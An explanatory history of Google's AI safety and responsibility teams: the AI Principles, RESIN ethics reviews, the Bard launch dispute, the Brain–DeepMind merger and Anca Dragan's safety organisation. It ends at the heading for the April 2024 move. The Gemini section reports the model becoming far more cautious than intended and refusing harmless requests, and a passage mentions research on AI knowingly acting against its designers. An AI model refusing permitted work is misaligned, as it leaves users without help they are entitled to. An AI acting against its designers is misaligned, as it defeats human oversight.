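# How Google moved its AI safety and responsibility teams into Google DeepMind, and moved one out again

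## Who did safety and responsibility work at Google before 2023

Google's AI safety and responsibility teams study, test and set rules for the artificial intelligence that the company builds. In April 2023 Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London laboratory under the same parent company, Alphabet, to form Google DeepMind. A year later it moved its Responsible AI teams, who work on fairness, transparency and the social effects of AI, into the new unit. According to reports in August 2026, a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind for global affairs, the corporate division that handles lobbying and public policy.

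Before the merger, teams in three places did most of the safety and responsibility work. DeepMind had its own safety researchers and review committee. Google Research, the division that contained the Brain team, had a large responsible AI group. Responsible Innovation, a team in a compliance office inside global affairs, reviewed projects from all over Google. Each had a separate chain of managers, and the chains joined only near the level of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

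### Two kinds of work

Frontier safety research studies severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as loss of human control or help with weapons, and ways to prevent them. Much of it starts from the difficulty of checking an AI system's answer to a question such as whether a long contract is safe to sign. DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team worked on this problem with far more capable systems in mind. Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, described its aim as making such systems do what people want, even when people struggle to know what they want. Shah and Irving also discuss debate, a proposed method in which two AI agents argue over an answer, using evidence and counterarguments, and a person judges.

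Product responsibility work means reviewing, testing and setting rules for products that people use now, on matters such as bias, privacy, child safety and false information. One example is gender errors in Google Translate. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, but English needs a "he" or "she", so software that translates one sentence at a time has to guess and may call a woman "he" halfway through her biography. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reports that researchers tested for these errors using Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries. Models that used the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than the older sentence-by-sentence models.

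The two were never clearly separated. Shah and Irving's examples of work included both a paper on harms that language models already cause and papers on long-term risk.

A reporting line is the chain of managers to whom a team answers. Those managers set its budget and priorities and hear its objections. Safety and responsibility teams need their objections heard much more than most teams do, because part of their job is to tell colleagues when something is wrong with a paper, a model or a launch. If the manager who hears the complaint wants the launch, the team can only appeal further up the same chain, to people who also decide its funding and its members' jobs.

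### The AI Principles of 2018

Google's standard for such objections was the AI Principles, which Pichai published in June 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google algorithms to analyse drone footage (Dave, 2024, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, WIRED).

Google set seven objectives for its AI applications. They should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, undergo building and testing for safety, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other principles. It also named four areas it would stay out of:

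- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The first exclusion let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

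Most of this concerns products and their uses. The two commitments in the Principles closest to frontier safety are to design AI cautiously, testing it in constrained environments where appropriate, and to keep it under "appropriate human direction and control".

In December 2018 Google added a formal review structure of three groups, according to Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018). 9to5Google reported that the Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and initial assessments, and that its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists. Google reported "hundreds" of reviews in 2022 and said most projects were approved to launch if they adopted the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, a language model for dialogue, went through eleven reviews.

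The same report describes a review of Google's image generators, Parti and Imagen. Reviewers foresaw deepfakes, pornographic pictures and images of violence, so the company blocked the generation of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained that rival models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, because its own assessment found that the model tended to generate people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes in pictures of people at work. A review could therefore delay a product, though this is Google's account of its own process, and the company chose which cases to include.

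Not every product went through this review. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" a review before launch. Dave reports that most teams did not have to request one, whereas every project had to undergo a privacy review.

### Google Research and the Ethical AI team

Jeff Dean led Google's AI and research work, including Google Research. He had co-founded the Brain team, whose researchers, according to The Next Web, developed the transformer, the neural network design on which ChatGPT runs. The division also included the much smaller Ethical AI team, co-led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was best known for showing that facial recognition algorithms identified White people more accurately than Black people.

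Gebru left Google in early December 2020, after executives demanded that she retract a research paper critical of the company's technology or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru said that Google fired her by email, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). The two sides have never agreed on which happened. Two weeks after she left, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a long list of demands, including changes of leadership.

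In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its corporate network. A spokesperson said she was under internal investigation, according to VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation*. Google later ended her employment, months after it had ended Gebru's. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* (2022) attributes both exits to the dispute over the paper on large language models, and reports that Google disputes this account.

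On 18 February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had worked on site reliability and public Wi-Fi. *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021) announced her group as a new centre of expertise within Google Research. The centre included the Ethical AI team, several other fairness teams and the engineers who built fairness products. Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021), citing Reuters, put the number of teams at ten, but Tulsee Doshi, the centre's head of product, later said there were five or six. The Verge reported that the Ethical AI team learned of the change from the news.

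The reporting lines explain much of the anger. Megan Kacholia, the manager who dismissed Gebru, had overseen the Ethical AI researchers, so anyone on the team who objected to the dismissal answered to the person who had carried it out. The reorganization removed Kacholia from the reporting line but kept Dean in it, because Croak reported to him. A few days after the dismissal, Dean and Kacholia had represented management at a meeting with researchers that Croak moderated.

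Google also said in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had updated its research review process to make it more consistent and transparent, and had appointed personnel specialists to review certain sensitive exits. But Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist who left the Ethical AI team in February 2022, told Tech Brew that the approval of papers was "arbitrary" and depended heavily on the reviewer. Croak had promised in May 2021 to double the AI ethics staff to 200. A year later, Google would not give a timetable or a headcount, and Hanna said the staff had not doubled.

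By then the group was called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Its place in the research division, separate from Search, Ads and YouTube, weakened it in a different way. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the group, said those divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from his colleagues, who had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product. He said YouTube and Safe Search did approach the group, but they were exceptions. He still thought the company was broadly "heading in the right direction". Google put him on paid leave the week the article appeared. Doshi was more positive, saying that a single organisation with a single set of leaders had brought more visibility at the top and more lines of communication.

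The regrouping gave responsible-AI researchers a vice president to speak for them but no say over launches. Dylan Baker, a software engineer who left with Hanna, thought even that representation was fragile: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could."

### DeepMind, a company apart

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind remained a registered British company and filed its own accounts, including those for 2021 (DeepMind, *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, 2022). Until the start of 2023, Alphabet counted it among its "Other Bets", the investments with less immediate effect on the business. Alba and Love (2023) also report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* that people inside the company tended to see DeepMind as a place for ideas that might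 have no direct application in Google's products.

DeepMind's founders had wanted firmer protection. 9to5Google, citing *1843* magazine, reported that Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before Google bought DeepMind. Under the reported agreement, an Ethics Board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks) that DeepMind built. The account of the agreement relies on an unnamed source, and the board's membership was unknown.

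DeepMind also asked Google for more independence. Google refused after years of negotiations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Parmy Olson that The Verge summarised in May 2021. One of the founders' ideas was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. DeepMind still operated separately day to day, but Alphabet could merge it into another unit, and did so two years later.

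DeepMind's frontier safety researchers formed a section called Technical AGI Safety, which included Scalable Alignment and an Alignment Team. Scalable Alignment ran a few focused projects on the strongest models available. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and studied how an AI system might come to knowingly act against its designers' wishes. Shah and Irving explain that each new project there needed an argument for how it would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. More than 100 people at the lab came to a two-hour workshop the researchers held on alignment.

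DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli et al., 2022) describes a rotating membership of machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. The committee could suggest changing or slowing research, or ask for outside consultation; the paper mentions no power to stop a project outright. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside specialists, who thought AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. They also persuaded the company to release the low-confidence predictions it had planned to withhold. The committee then endorsed free release. The review was careful, but nearly everyone wanted AlphaFold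 published, so it is weak evidence of how the committee would have handled a model that Google wanted to sell.

### The chart on the eve of the merger

In January 2023, Croak and Gennai still signed *Responsible AI* (2023) as heads of two separate organisations, and Croak still wrote *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (2023) as a vice president of Google Research. By then, the Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai ran, had moved into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google presented the move as more centralised governance. Dave writes that some team members feared it would shift their work towards protecting Google.

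| Group | Division | Head | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain team | Google Research | Jeff Dean, as head of Google's AI research | General AI research |
| Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology | Google Research | Marian Croak | Research and tools on fairness, transparency and social effects |
| Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in global affairs | Jen Gennai | Reviews against the AI Principles, internal policy, training |
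| Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, as head of DeepMind | Frontier safety research |
| Institutional Review Committee | DeepMind | Rotating panel of experts | Fortnightly review of DeepMind's projects and papers |

Trust and Safety, Google's central team against abuse and harmful content, stood outside all of these, though Gennai had come from there.

The two groups that worked most closely together were Croak's and Gennai's. In *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), Croak says that they "work hand in hand", and the Translate test set supports this. Gennai's reviewers asked for a data card, which records how a dataset was made, and a designer on Croak's team helped to produce it. Jana worked for Gennai, so this is a friendly account. Contact between Croak's researchers and the big product divisions was less consistent and, as Lemoine described it, depended on persuasion.

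DeepMind seems to have had little contact with the other two. Brain and DeepMind had become rivals, according to The Next Web, and the partners Shah and Irving name for their safety work are all inside DeepMind, including its Ethics and Society team. A researcher in London worried about losing control of AI and a reviewer checking a Google product for bias had different managers and committees, and mostly different colleagues. However, DeepMind described its Operating Principles as consistent with Google's AI Principles, and its list of work it would not pursue included Google's four exclusions.

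## April 2023: Google Brain and DeepMind merge

On 20 April 2023 Google combined the Brain team and DeepMind into one unit, Google DeepMind, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told employees about the merger, then announced it publicly the same day in the post *Google DeepMind*. All of DeepMind joined the new unit. The Brain team came from Google Research, which kept Marian Croak's responsible AI group. A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai added that the unit had also taken in "other researchers" who worked on increasingly capable and general AI systems, so the people Google chose to join DeepMind's existing staff were those who built models.

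### What Pichai and Hassabis told their staff

Pichai's main argument for the merger was speed. He wrote that AI was advancing faster than ever, and that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The first big project, which became Gemini, would be a series of multimodal models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, many people thought of general AI as science fiction. He thought it could bring about one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history, and that the new unit would develop it sooner. Staff would have to work faster, he wrote, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions.

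Both men also promised safety. Pichai wrote that the unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", implying that one unit would do this better than two. Hassabis wrote only "safely and responsibly", and argued that building very capable AI safely meant solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, which required greater speed. Neither explained how the merger would make a model safer or named a safety team, test or review that would change.

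Pichai repeated both promises to investors five days later, in Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023). The only concrete safety measure he described was unrelated to the merger: Perspective API, a tool that helps find and reduce toxic text in language models' training data.

### Who answered to whom

| Person or group | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind, an Alphabet company outside Google | Chief executive of Google DeepMind, inside Google |
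| Brain team | Google Research, under Jeff Dean | Google DeepMind, under Hassabis |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI and research work | Chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai |
| Responsible AI teams | Google Research, under Dean | Google Research, under James Manyika |

Hassabis gained the most from the merger, keeping DeepMind and adding the Brain team. He led the combined unit until August 2026, when Google announced that he would become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pichai wrote that Dean would report to him but did not say whom Hassabis would report to. In an interview with Patel (2023), *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Hassabis said that being a chief executive inside Google was "pretty similar" to being one inside Alphabet because DeepMind had long worked closely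 with Google's product teams.

Hassabis's deputies came from both labs, but DeepMind's people held the senior research posts. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Brain, reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research. Eli Collins, who had run products at Google Research, joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). Kavukcuoglu was also to chair a new Scientific Board with members from across the combined groups. Hassabis said the board would oversee the progress and direction of research, and he did not mention safety among its tasks.

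Pichai called Dean's new role as chief scientist "elevated" and put him in charge of the most important technical projects, starting with the multimodal models. But two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. The two accounts are compatible, since Dean kept a great deal of technical influence but gave up his authority over the people in Google Research.

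Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, took over Google Research alongside the teams he already had. Pichai wrote that the division would keep working on responsible AI, quantum computing, climate, health and the theory of algorithms, among other subjects. Most of these have little to do with building large language models.

The merger affected the responsible-AI researchers more than the announcement suggested. Until April 2023, the Brain researchers who built Google's language models and the researchers who studied those models' social effects both answered indirectly to Dean, who could settle disputes between them. After the merger, the builders answered to Hassabis and the responsible-AI researchers to Manyika. The only executive with authority over both groups was Pichai, who ran all of Alphabet. Dean still advised both divisions as chief scientist but managed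 neither.

One advantage of this arrangement was that a researcher who objected to something in Gemini would be complaining to Manyika, who was not responsible for delivering it. But Manyika also had no authority over Gemini. Croak's group already had to rely on persuasion with Search and YouTube, and now it had to do the same with Google's main AI project. The arrangement lasted a year, until Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the models were built.

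### The safety researchers

Pichai and Hassabis did not mention either lab's safety researchers. Hassabis expected employees to have "lots of questions" about what the new unit would look like for their teams. He promised answers as quickly as possible and pointed employees to a town hall the next day.

All of DeepMind joined the merger, so its Technical AGI Safety section almost certainly moved into Google DeepMind. Within the new unit, the section's managers still ultimately reported to Hassabis, but his job had changed. Before the merger he ran a research company whose remit, he told Patel, was to advance research into general AI and speed up scientific discovery. That remit was part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind. Now he was also responsible for the models that Google's next products would run on, so he had much more to lose if his safety researchers' objections caused a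 delay.

Anyone at Google Brain who worked on safety presumably moved with the team, but neither announcement gives names or numbers. Nor is it clear from the announcements whether DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee would now review Brain's work too, which was probably the most practical safety question the merger raised. Either the people who built Google's language models came under DeepMind's form of review, or the merged unit had two standards of review.

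### DeepMind's costs move first

On 2 February 2023, eleven weeks before the merger, Alphabet (2023) announced a change in how it would report DeepMind's costs. They had been part of Other Bets, the reporting segment for a collection of smaller businesses. Starting with the first quarter, Alphabet would count them as corporate costs, which it does not assign to any segment. Alphabet said it made the change because DeepMind was collaborating more with the rest of the company.

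Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, was more explicit when an analyst asked about spending on Other Bets during Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023). She said Alphabet consolidates an Other Bet only when it supports products and services within Google or Alphabet more broadly. She cited Chronicle as a precedent, which Alphabet had folded into Google Cloud as part of its cybersecurity offering. She said DeepMind's research was "core" to the future of Alphabet's products.

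In the first-quarter results that Alphabet (2023) published on 25 April, the change helped reduce Other Bets' reported operating loss for 2022 from $6.08 billion to $4.64 billion. The difference of about $1.4 billion does not measure DeepMind's cost, because Alphabet changed how it shared out other costs at the same time. That second change was large enough that the corporate line's loss for 2022 fell from $2.68 billion to $1.30 billion, even though DeepMind's costs had moved into it. Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023), published on the day of the merger, announced that all of Google DeepMind would appear on the corporate line from the second quarter.

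The accounting change left reporting lines unchanged, and Hassabis still ran DeepMind as a separate company. But the change showed how Alphabet's leadership had come to see DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had once asked Google for more independence. By February 2023, Alphabet was telling investors that DeepMind's work supported every part of the business, which under Porat's rule was the reason to bring it in.

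### Safety or competition

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Pichai declared a "code red" in response, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. On the February earnings call, he promised to make Google's language models available within "weeks and months". When an analyst asked how Google could do this without sacrificing quality or trust, Pichai said it would release some products as experiments or beta features and scale up slowly. In March, Google launched its chatbot, Bard. SiliconANGLE notes reports from the same month that Brain and DeepMind, after years of separate and sometimes rival work, had already teamed up on a model to challenge OpenAI's GPT-4. On this timeline, the merger made permanent a collaboration that had begun in response to competition.

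Alba and Love describe a Bloomberg report, published the day before the merger, in which Google workers said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. The workers were unnamed, and the products they discussed came before Google DeepMind. Still, their complaints describe the conditions in which Pichai promised that faster work would also be safer.

When Patel suggested to Hassabis in July 2023 that ChatGPT had led to the merger, Hassabis called the timeline correct but the connection "more indirect". He said several labs, including his own, already had language models of roughly the same ability and were surprised by the public's appetite for them. In his account, the reaction to ChatGPT confirmed that AI was ready to move from the laboratory into products. That called for a different approach to research, more attention to products and pooled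 computing power, so the groups' leaders and Pichai decided together on a merger. This account is more detailed than one of panic over a rival, but it still begins with competition.

He later gave a more practical explanation. In an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, he said that training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power and that even Google did not have enough for two such projects. This efficiency argument is a good reason to merge two labs, and it would have applied even if nobody at Google had felt threatened. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) similarly reports that he credited the merger with a faster pace.

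There is a case that the merger would improve safety, although Google never really made it. Two labs under one owner that compete for computing power and prestige have reasons to cut corners, and merging them ends the competition between them. A single unit can also apply one set of tests to one family of models, and DeepMind's alignment researchers would work much more closely with Google's most important model than they had in a separate company. There is also little reason to doubt that Hassabis took severe risks seriously. By July 2023 he had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

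Google did few of the things one would expect if safety had been a main purpose of the merger. It announced no head of safety for the new unit and no common review process, and it left its largest group of responsible-AI researchers in another division. The safety organisation under Anca Dragan came ten months later. Competition and the shortage of computing power explain the merger's timing and choice of people much better than safety does. The merged unit was not necessarily less safe than two separate labs would have been, since a reorganisation can have good effects that nobody planned.

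In April 2024, Pichai also named speed as the specific benefit of combining the two labs. He listed the merger among the changes that had improved "velocity and execution", and said it had helped accelerate the Gemini models. He wrote more generally that the unit's breakthroughs had put Google on a path to advanced, safe and responsible AI.

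## January and February 2024: an ethics review team is split and a safety organisation is created

In January 2024 Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team, known inside the company as RESIN, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles. In February, Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The announcement coincided with an embarrassing failure of Gemini's image generator. The two changes came only weeks apart, but they happened in different divisions and there is no sign that Google planned them together.

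### How a review worked

Most reviews began with a request from the people building something. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline, divides the work into four steps:

1. At intake, any team could ask for advice. Reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas, and picked out the Principles that applied.
2. The reviewers analysed the scale of the possible benefits and harms. They compared the project with earlier decisions, much as a court uses precedents, and consulted Google's own specialists in privacy, security or fairness.
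3. They recommended tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and changes that would reduce the harm. Sometimes they also asked outside advisers, such as human rights experts.
4. They decided whether Google should pursue the application. If the decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives made it instead.

Reviewers could formally reject a project, but Google's 2022 update listed only three outcomes: approval, approval with recommendations, and a more thorough rework.

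That year the team also adopted a new method for judging risk, which it defined as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers estimated the risk a product would carry without safeguards and considered the harm of not launching it. For example, software that helps doctors diagnose disease may raise fairness and privacy problems, but patients also lose something if Google withholds it.

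The list of forbidden applications needed interpretation too. Google had promised not to build surveillance technology that violates "internationally accepted norms", but countries disagree about what counts as surveillance. In 2022 RESIN tested a procedure in which reviewers looked first at the end use, then at whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and finally at possible safeguards, such as a contract requiring customers to blur faces. Any acceptable use had to be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. One project that raised the question was Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images. The reviewers concluded that its environmental value outweighed its potential for harm.

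### Who had to ask, and how many did

Teams working on Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search all requested ethics reviews in 2022, but two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that these reviews were almost entirely voluntary (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics, identity and children. Gennai's team had to review work on the sensitive subjects.

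By the end of that year, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) made the much stronger claim that the company reviewed all generative AI projects (systems that produce text, images or other content) and gave particular attention to areas such as health, finance, employment, government work and biometrics. The rule may have changed during 2023, or the employees and the company may have meant different things by a review.

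Google reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than double the 2022 total. Most of them concerned putting generative models into products and features. Google had counted just over 100 reviews in the first six months after publishing the Principles in 2018.

RESIN had about 30 people, so 500 reviews a year is about 17 per person, on top of the team's training and policy work. The team had help from Principles Pioneers, trained volunteers who could spend up to a fifth of their working time on the Principles. By the end of 2022 there were 423 of them at 98 of Google's international offices. Cloud, Health and the hardware division also had their own versions of the review. The total of 500 doesn't show how thorough a typical review was or how often one changed a product.

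In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, an anonymous former employee described a disorderly system. Staff allocated cases through a process called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, which ran on a Google form. It sent no alerts, and reviewers had no deadline unless someone pointed out an upcoming launch. Cases could sit with people on leave, and some reviewers had no technical background. A Google spokesperson said the account misrepresented how the company launches its AI products. The complaint about the lack of deadlines is believable for a team whose caseload had more than doubled in a year, but nobody else has confirmed it.

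### Bard

The best-documented disputed review is that of Bard, the chatbot Google launched in March 2023. In December 2022, after Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai suggested to her team at a meeting that it might need to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. She said a product still had to score 100% on child safety, but on fairness it "might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and still launch.

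In February 2023 an employee posted a message to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and was not ready to launch. Gennai overruled them, people with knowledge of the episode told Bloomberg.

Gennai gave a different account, saying that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business alleged that she had edited the reviewers' responses and pushed the product upwards despite their warnings. Gennai also defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demos did not usually go through the same steps. The former employee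 rejected that defence.

The important disagreement is whether Gennai softened or strengthened her team's warning, and only the documents could settle that. But by her own account, the people who made the decision came from the parts of the company that wanted a chatbot. This was close to the written procedure, which sent the biggest cases to senior executives. A year earlier, Google had held back its Imagen image generator after a review. The reviewers' advice carried more weight when Google did not think it would lose its position in search by waiting.

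Current and former workers also told Bloomberg that Google had instructed ethics and safety staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Others at the company thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied the AI Principles.

### Compliance or protection of users

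By then RESIN had moved into the compliance office of global affairs. Google had wanted more centralised governance, while some team members feared they would end up protecting the company rather than its users.

Google's own documents partly support that fear. In 2022 the company wrote that reviews prioritised AI's effects on people and on the setting where a product would probably be used. In 2023 it described folding the reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, its company-wide system for managing risk. Reviewers now assessed early designs against existing legal requirements, upcoming legislation, industry standards and the AI Principles, so three of the four tests came from outside the company. The change need not be worse for users, because privacy and child protection laws exist largely for their benefit. It could also give reviewers more leverage, since product managers find lawyers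 harder to ignore than ethicists. But many of the harms the Principles cover, such as pictures that reinforce stereotypes, are legal in most places.

The former employee described the change more bluntly, saying that risk assessments had stopped considering how a model might affect users and started considering what risk it posed to the business. This matches what RESIN's members had feared, but it is weak confirmation because the source is anonymous and could be one of the people who had voiced that fear. The 2023 update also still lists harms to users, including unfair bias, stereotypes and misinformation, among the topics reviews covered. Most likely, reviewers kept looking at harm to users while managers focused more on legal exposure.

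### The split

Gennai left the team suddenly in January 2024. She had co-written the AI Principles in 2017 and founded the team the following year, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the same month.

Google then divided the remaining staff. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that 10% stayed where they were and 90% went to Trust and Safety. For a team of about 30, that means about three people stayed and 27 moved. The article reported no layoffs. Fox Business later described RESIN as disbanded, which is a slight exaggeration.

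Google presented the change as a sign of its commitment to responsible AI. Pichai had recently put responsible AI development at the top of his priorities for 2024, but some employees doubted that the company could meet that goal after losing the founder of its main internal ethics watchdog and breaking up her team.

After the split, both halves of RESIN still ultimately answered to Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. Trust and Safety was also part of his division, as Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* notes. In 2026 Google moved Google DeepMind's responsibility team into the same division. The split made a larger difference lower down the reporting line. Before January, every reviewer worked for a director whose whole job was to apply the AI Principles. Afterwards, most worked for managers who also had to deal with spam, fraud and abuse across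 Google's services.

There was a reasonable case for this. A team of 30 could not closely examine every feature Google was adding to its products, whereas Trust and Safety already tested products and enforced rules on what they could show. An ethics reviewer working alongside the testers can see whether a recommended safeguard is effective. But nobody at Gennai's level was now responsible only for the Principles. If a product team refused to follow a reviewer's advice, the reviewer's manager would have other disputes to settle with that team.

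The review work continued. Google's next major publication on responsible AI, *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), came out in May with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, the vice president of Trust and Safety. She presented it as building on five years of annual reports about the AI Principles. It describes reviewers who assess a model by itself and again when Google puts it into a product, because the risks can differ. It also mentions a new team that attacks generative AI products to find unexpected failures. Google had come to treat responsibility as a "lifecycle" that runs from early research to monitoring after launch and is spread across many teams, and still describes it that way.

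RESIN's former members had also joined a team under strain. By early March, Google was cutting jobs in Trust and Safety, according to The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024). Google said it had planned the cuts long before as part of a wider cost-cutting effort, and people working directly on Gemini kept their jobs. A person familiar with the team said its workload was already overwhelming.

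### The AI Safety and Alignment organisation

In February, Google DeepMind announced an organisation that brought its existing safety teams together and added people to them. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reports that DeepMind was hiring for it, so Google meant it to grow beyond the original teams.

Dragan, the organisation's head, had been a staff research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Her laboratory at Berkeley studies algorithms for interaction between people and AI systems, which is close to the main problem in alignment research, getting a system to do what people actually want. She kept her university post and said the two jobs complemented each other. Innovation Village compared her organisation to a group that OpenAI had formed the year before.

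Her first tasks concerned Gemini. The organisation was to build safeguards into current models and those in development, and in the near term it would work on preventing misleading medical advice, protecting children and reducing bias. This was product responsibility work of a kind familiar to RESIN's reviewers. The organisation would also do frontier safety research, on the safety of artificial general intelligence. For the first time, one executive below Hassabis was responsible for both kinds of work on Google's main AI models.

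DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety section was already hiring in 2022, although WinBuzzer described safety around artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a new area for the organisation. The new AGI safety team probably gave this existing research programme more people and a clearer place in the company. In 2022 the researchers worked in a separate laboratory with few products of its own, whereas in 2024 they shared a head with the people responsible for how Gemini answered questions on subjects such as a child's fever.

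There are good reasons to combine safety work on current chatbots with alignment research. To stop a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, engineers have to write down the behaviour they want, train the model towards it and check whether the training worked in situations they did not foresee. Alignment researchers have to take the same steps with much more capable systems, and they can try their methods on a real model, Gemini. Researchers inside Google DeepMind could also change how a model was trained, whereas RESIN usually saw a project when its builders asked for a review.

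Urgent work on Gemini could crowd out slower research on controlling future systems. If Gemini gives bad medical advice, journalists will write about it the same day, but a gap in the control research can go unnoticed for years. A manager with a limited number of engineers will therefore be tempted to move them to Gemini. How much this happened depended on how Google DeepMind later divided the work among teams.

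Dragan's organisation reported to Hassabis, as DeepMind's safety researchers had since the merger, so its objections to a launch went to the executive responsible for delivering Gemini. The former RESIN reviewers could take complaints to an executive who did not build models, but they had less chance of getting a model changed. Croak's Responsible AI teams in Google Research, which also worked on bias, reported to Manyika. For a few weeks in early 2024, three groups in three divisions had a role in dealing with biased answers from Gemini, and Pichai was the only manager they shared.

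### The Gemini images

When Dragan's organisation was announced, the public was already mocking Gemini because its image generator had been producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google switched the feature off. On 23 February, the day after WinBuzzer's article, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was obviously wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on.

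RESIN had dealt with related problems before the failure. Google held Imagen back in 2022 partly because it tended to draw people with lighter skin. In 2023 reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that wanted professional-looking pictures, and agreed to allow photorealistic people subject to strict testing and safety filters. Tuning a model to show a wider range of people is an obvious remedy for the bias found in 2022, but Google tested it poorly in Gemini.

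The failure should not be blamed on the break-up of RESIN, which came only weeks before, as engineers may well have chosen the tuning earlier. But it showed how much Google now relied on Trust and Safety. The Star reports that a leader there asked for several volunteers to stand by in each block of time to quickly test Gemini on high-priority topics. Some employees had to work through the weekend.

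The former employee blamed both a culture that rewarded launches and Google's team structure. Reviewers could ask to test a product in development, but the generative AI and image search teams could refuse because they worked under different leaders from the fairness specialists.

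## April 2024: the Responsible AI teams move to Google DeepMind

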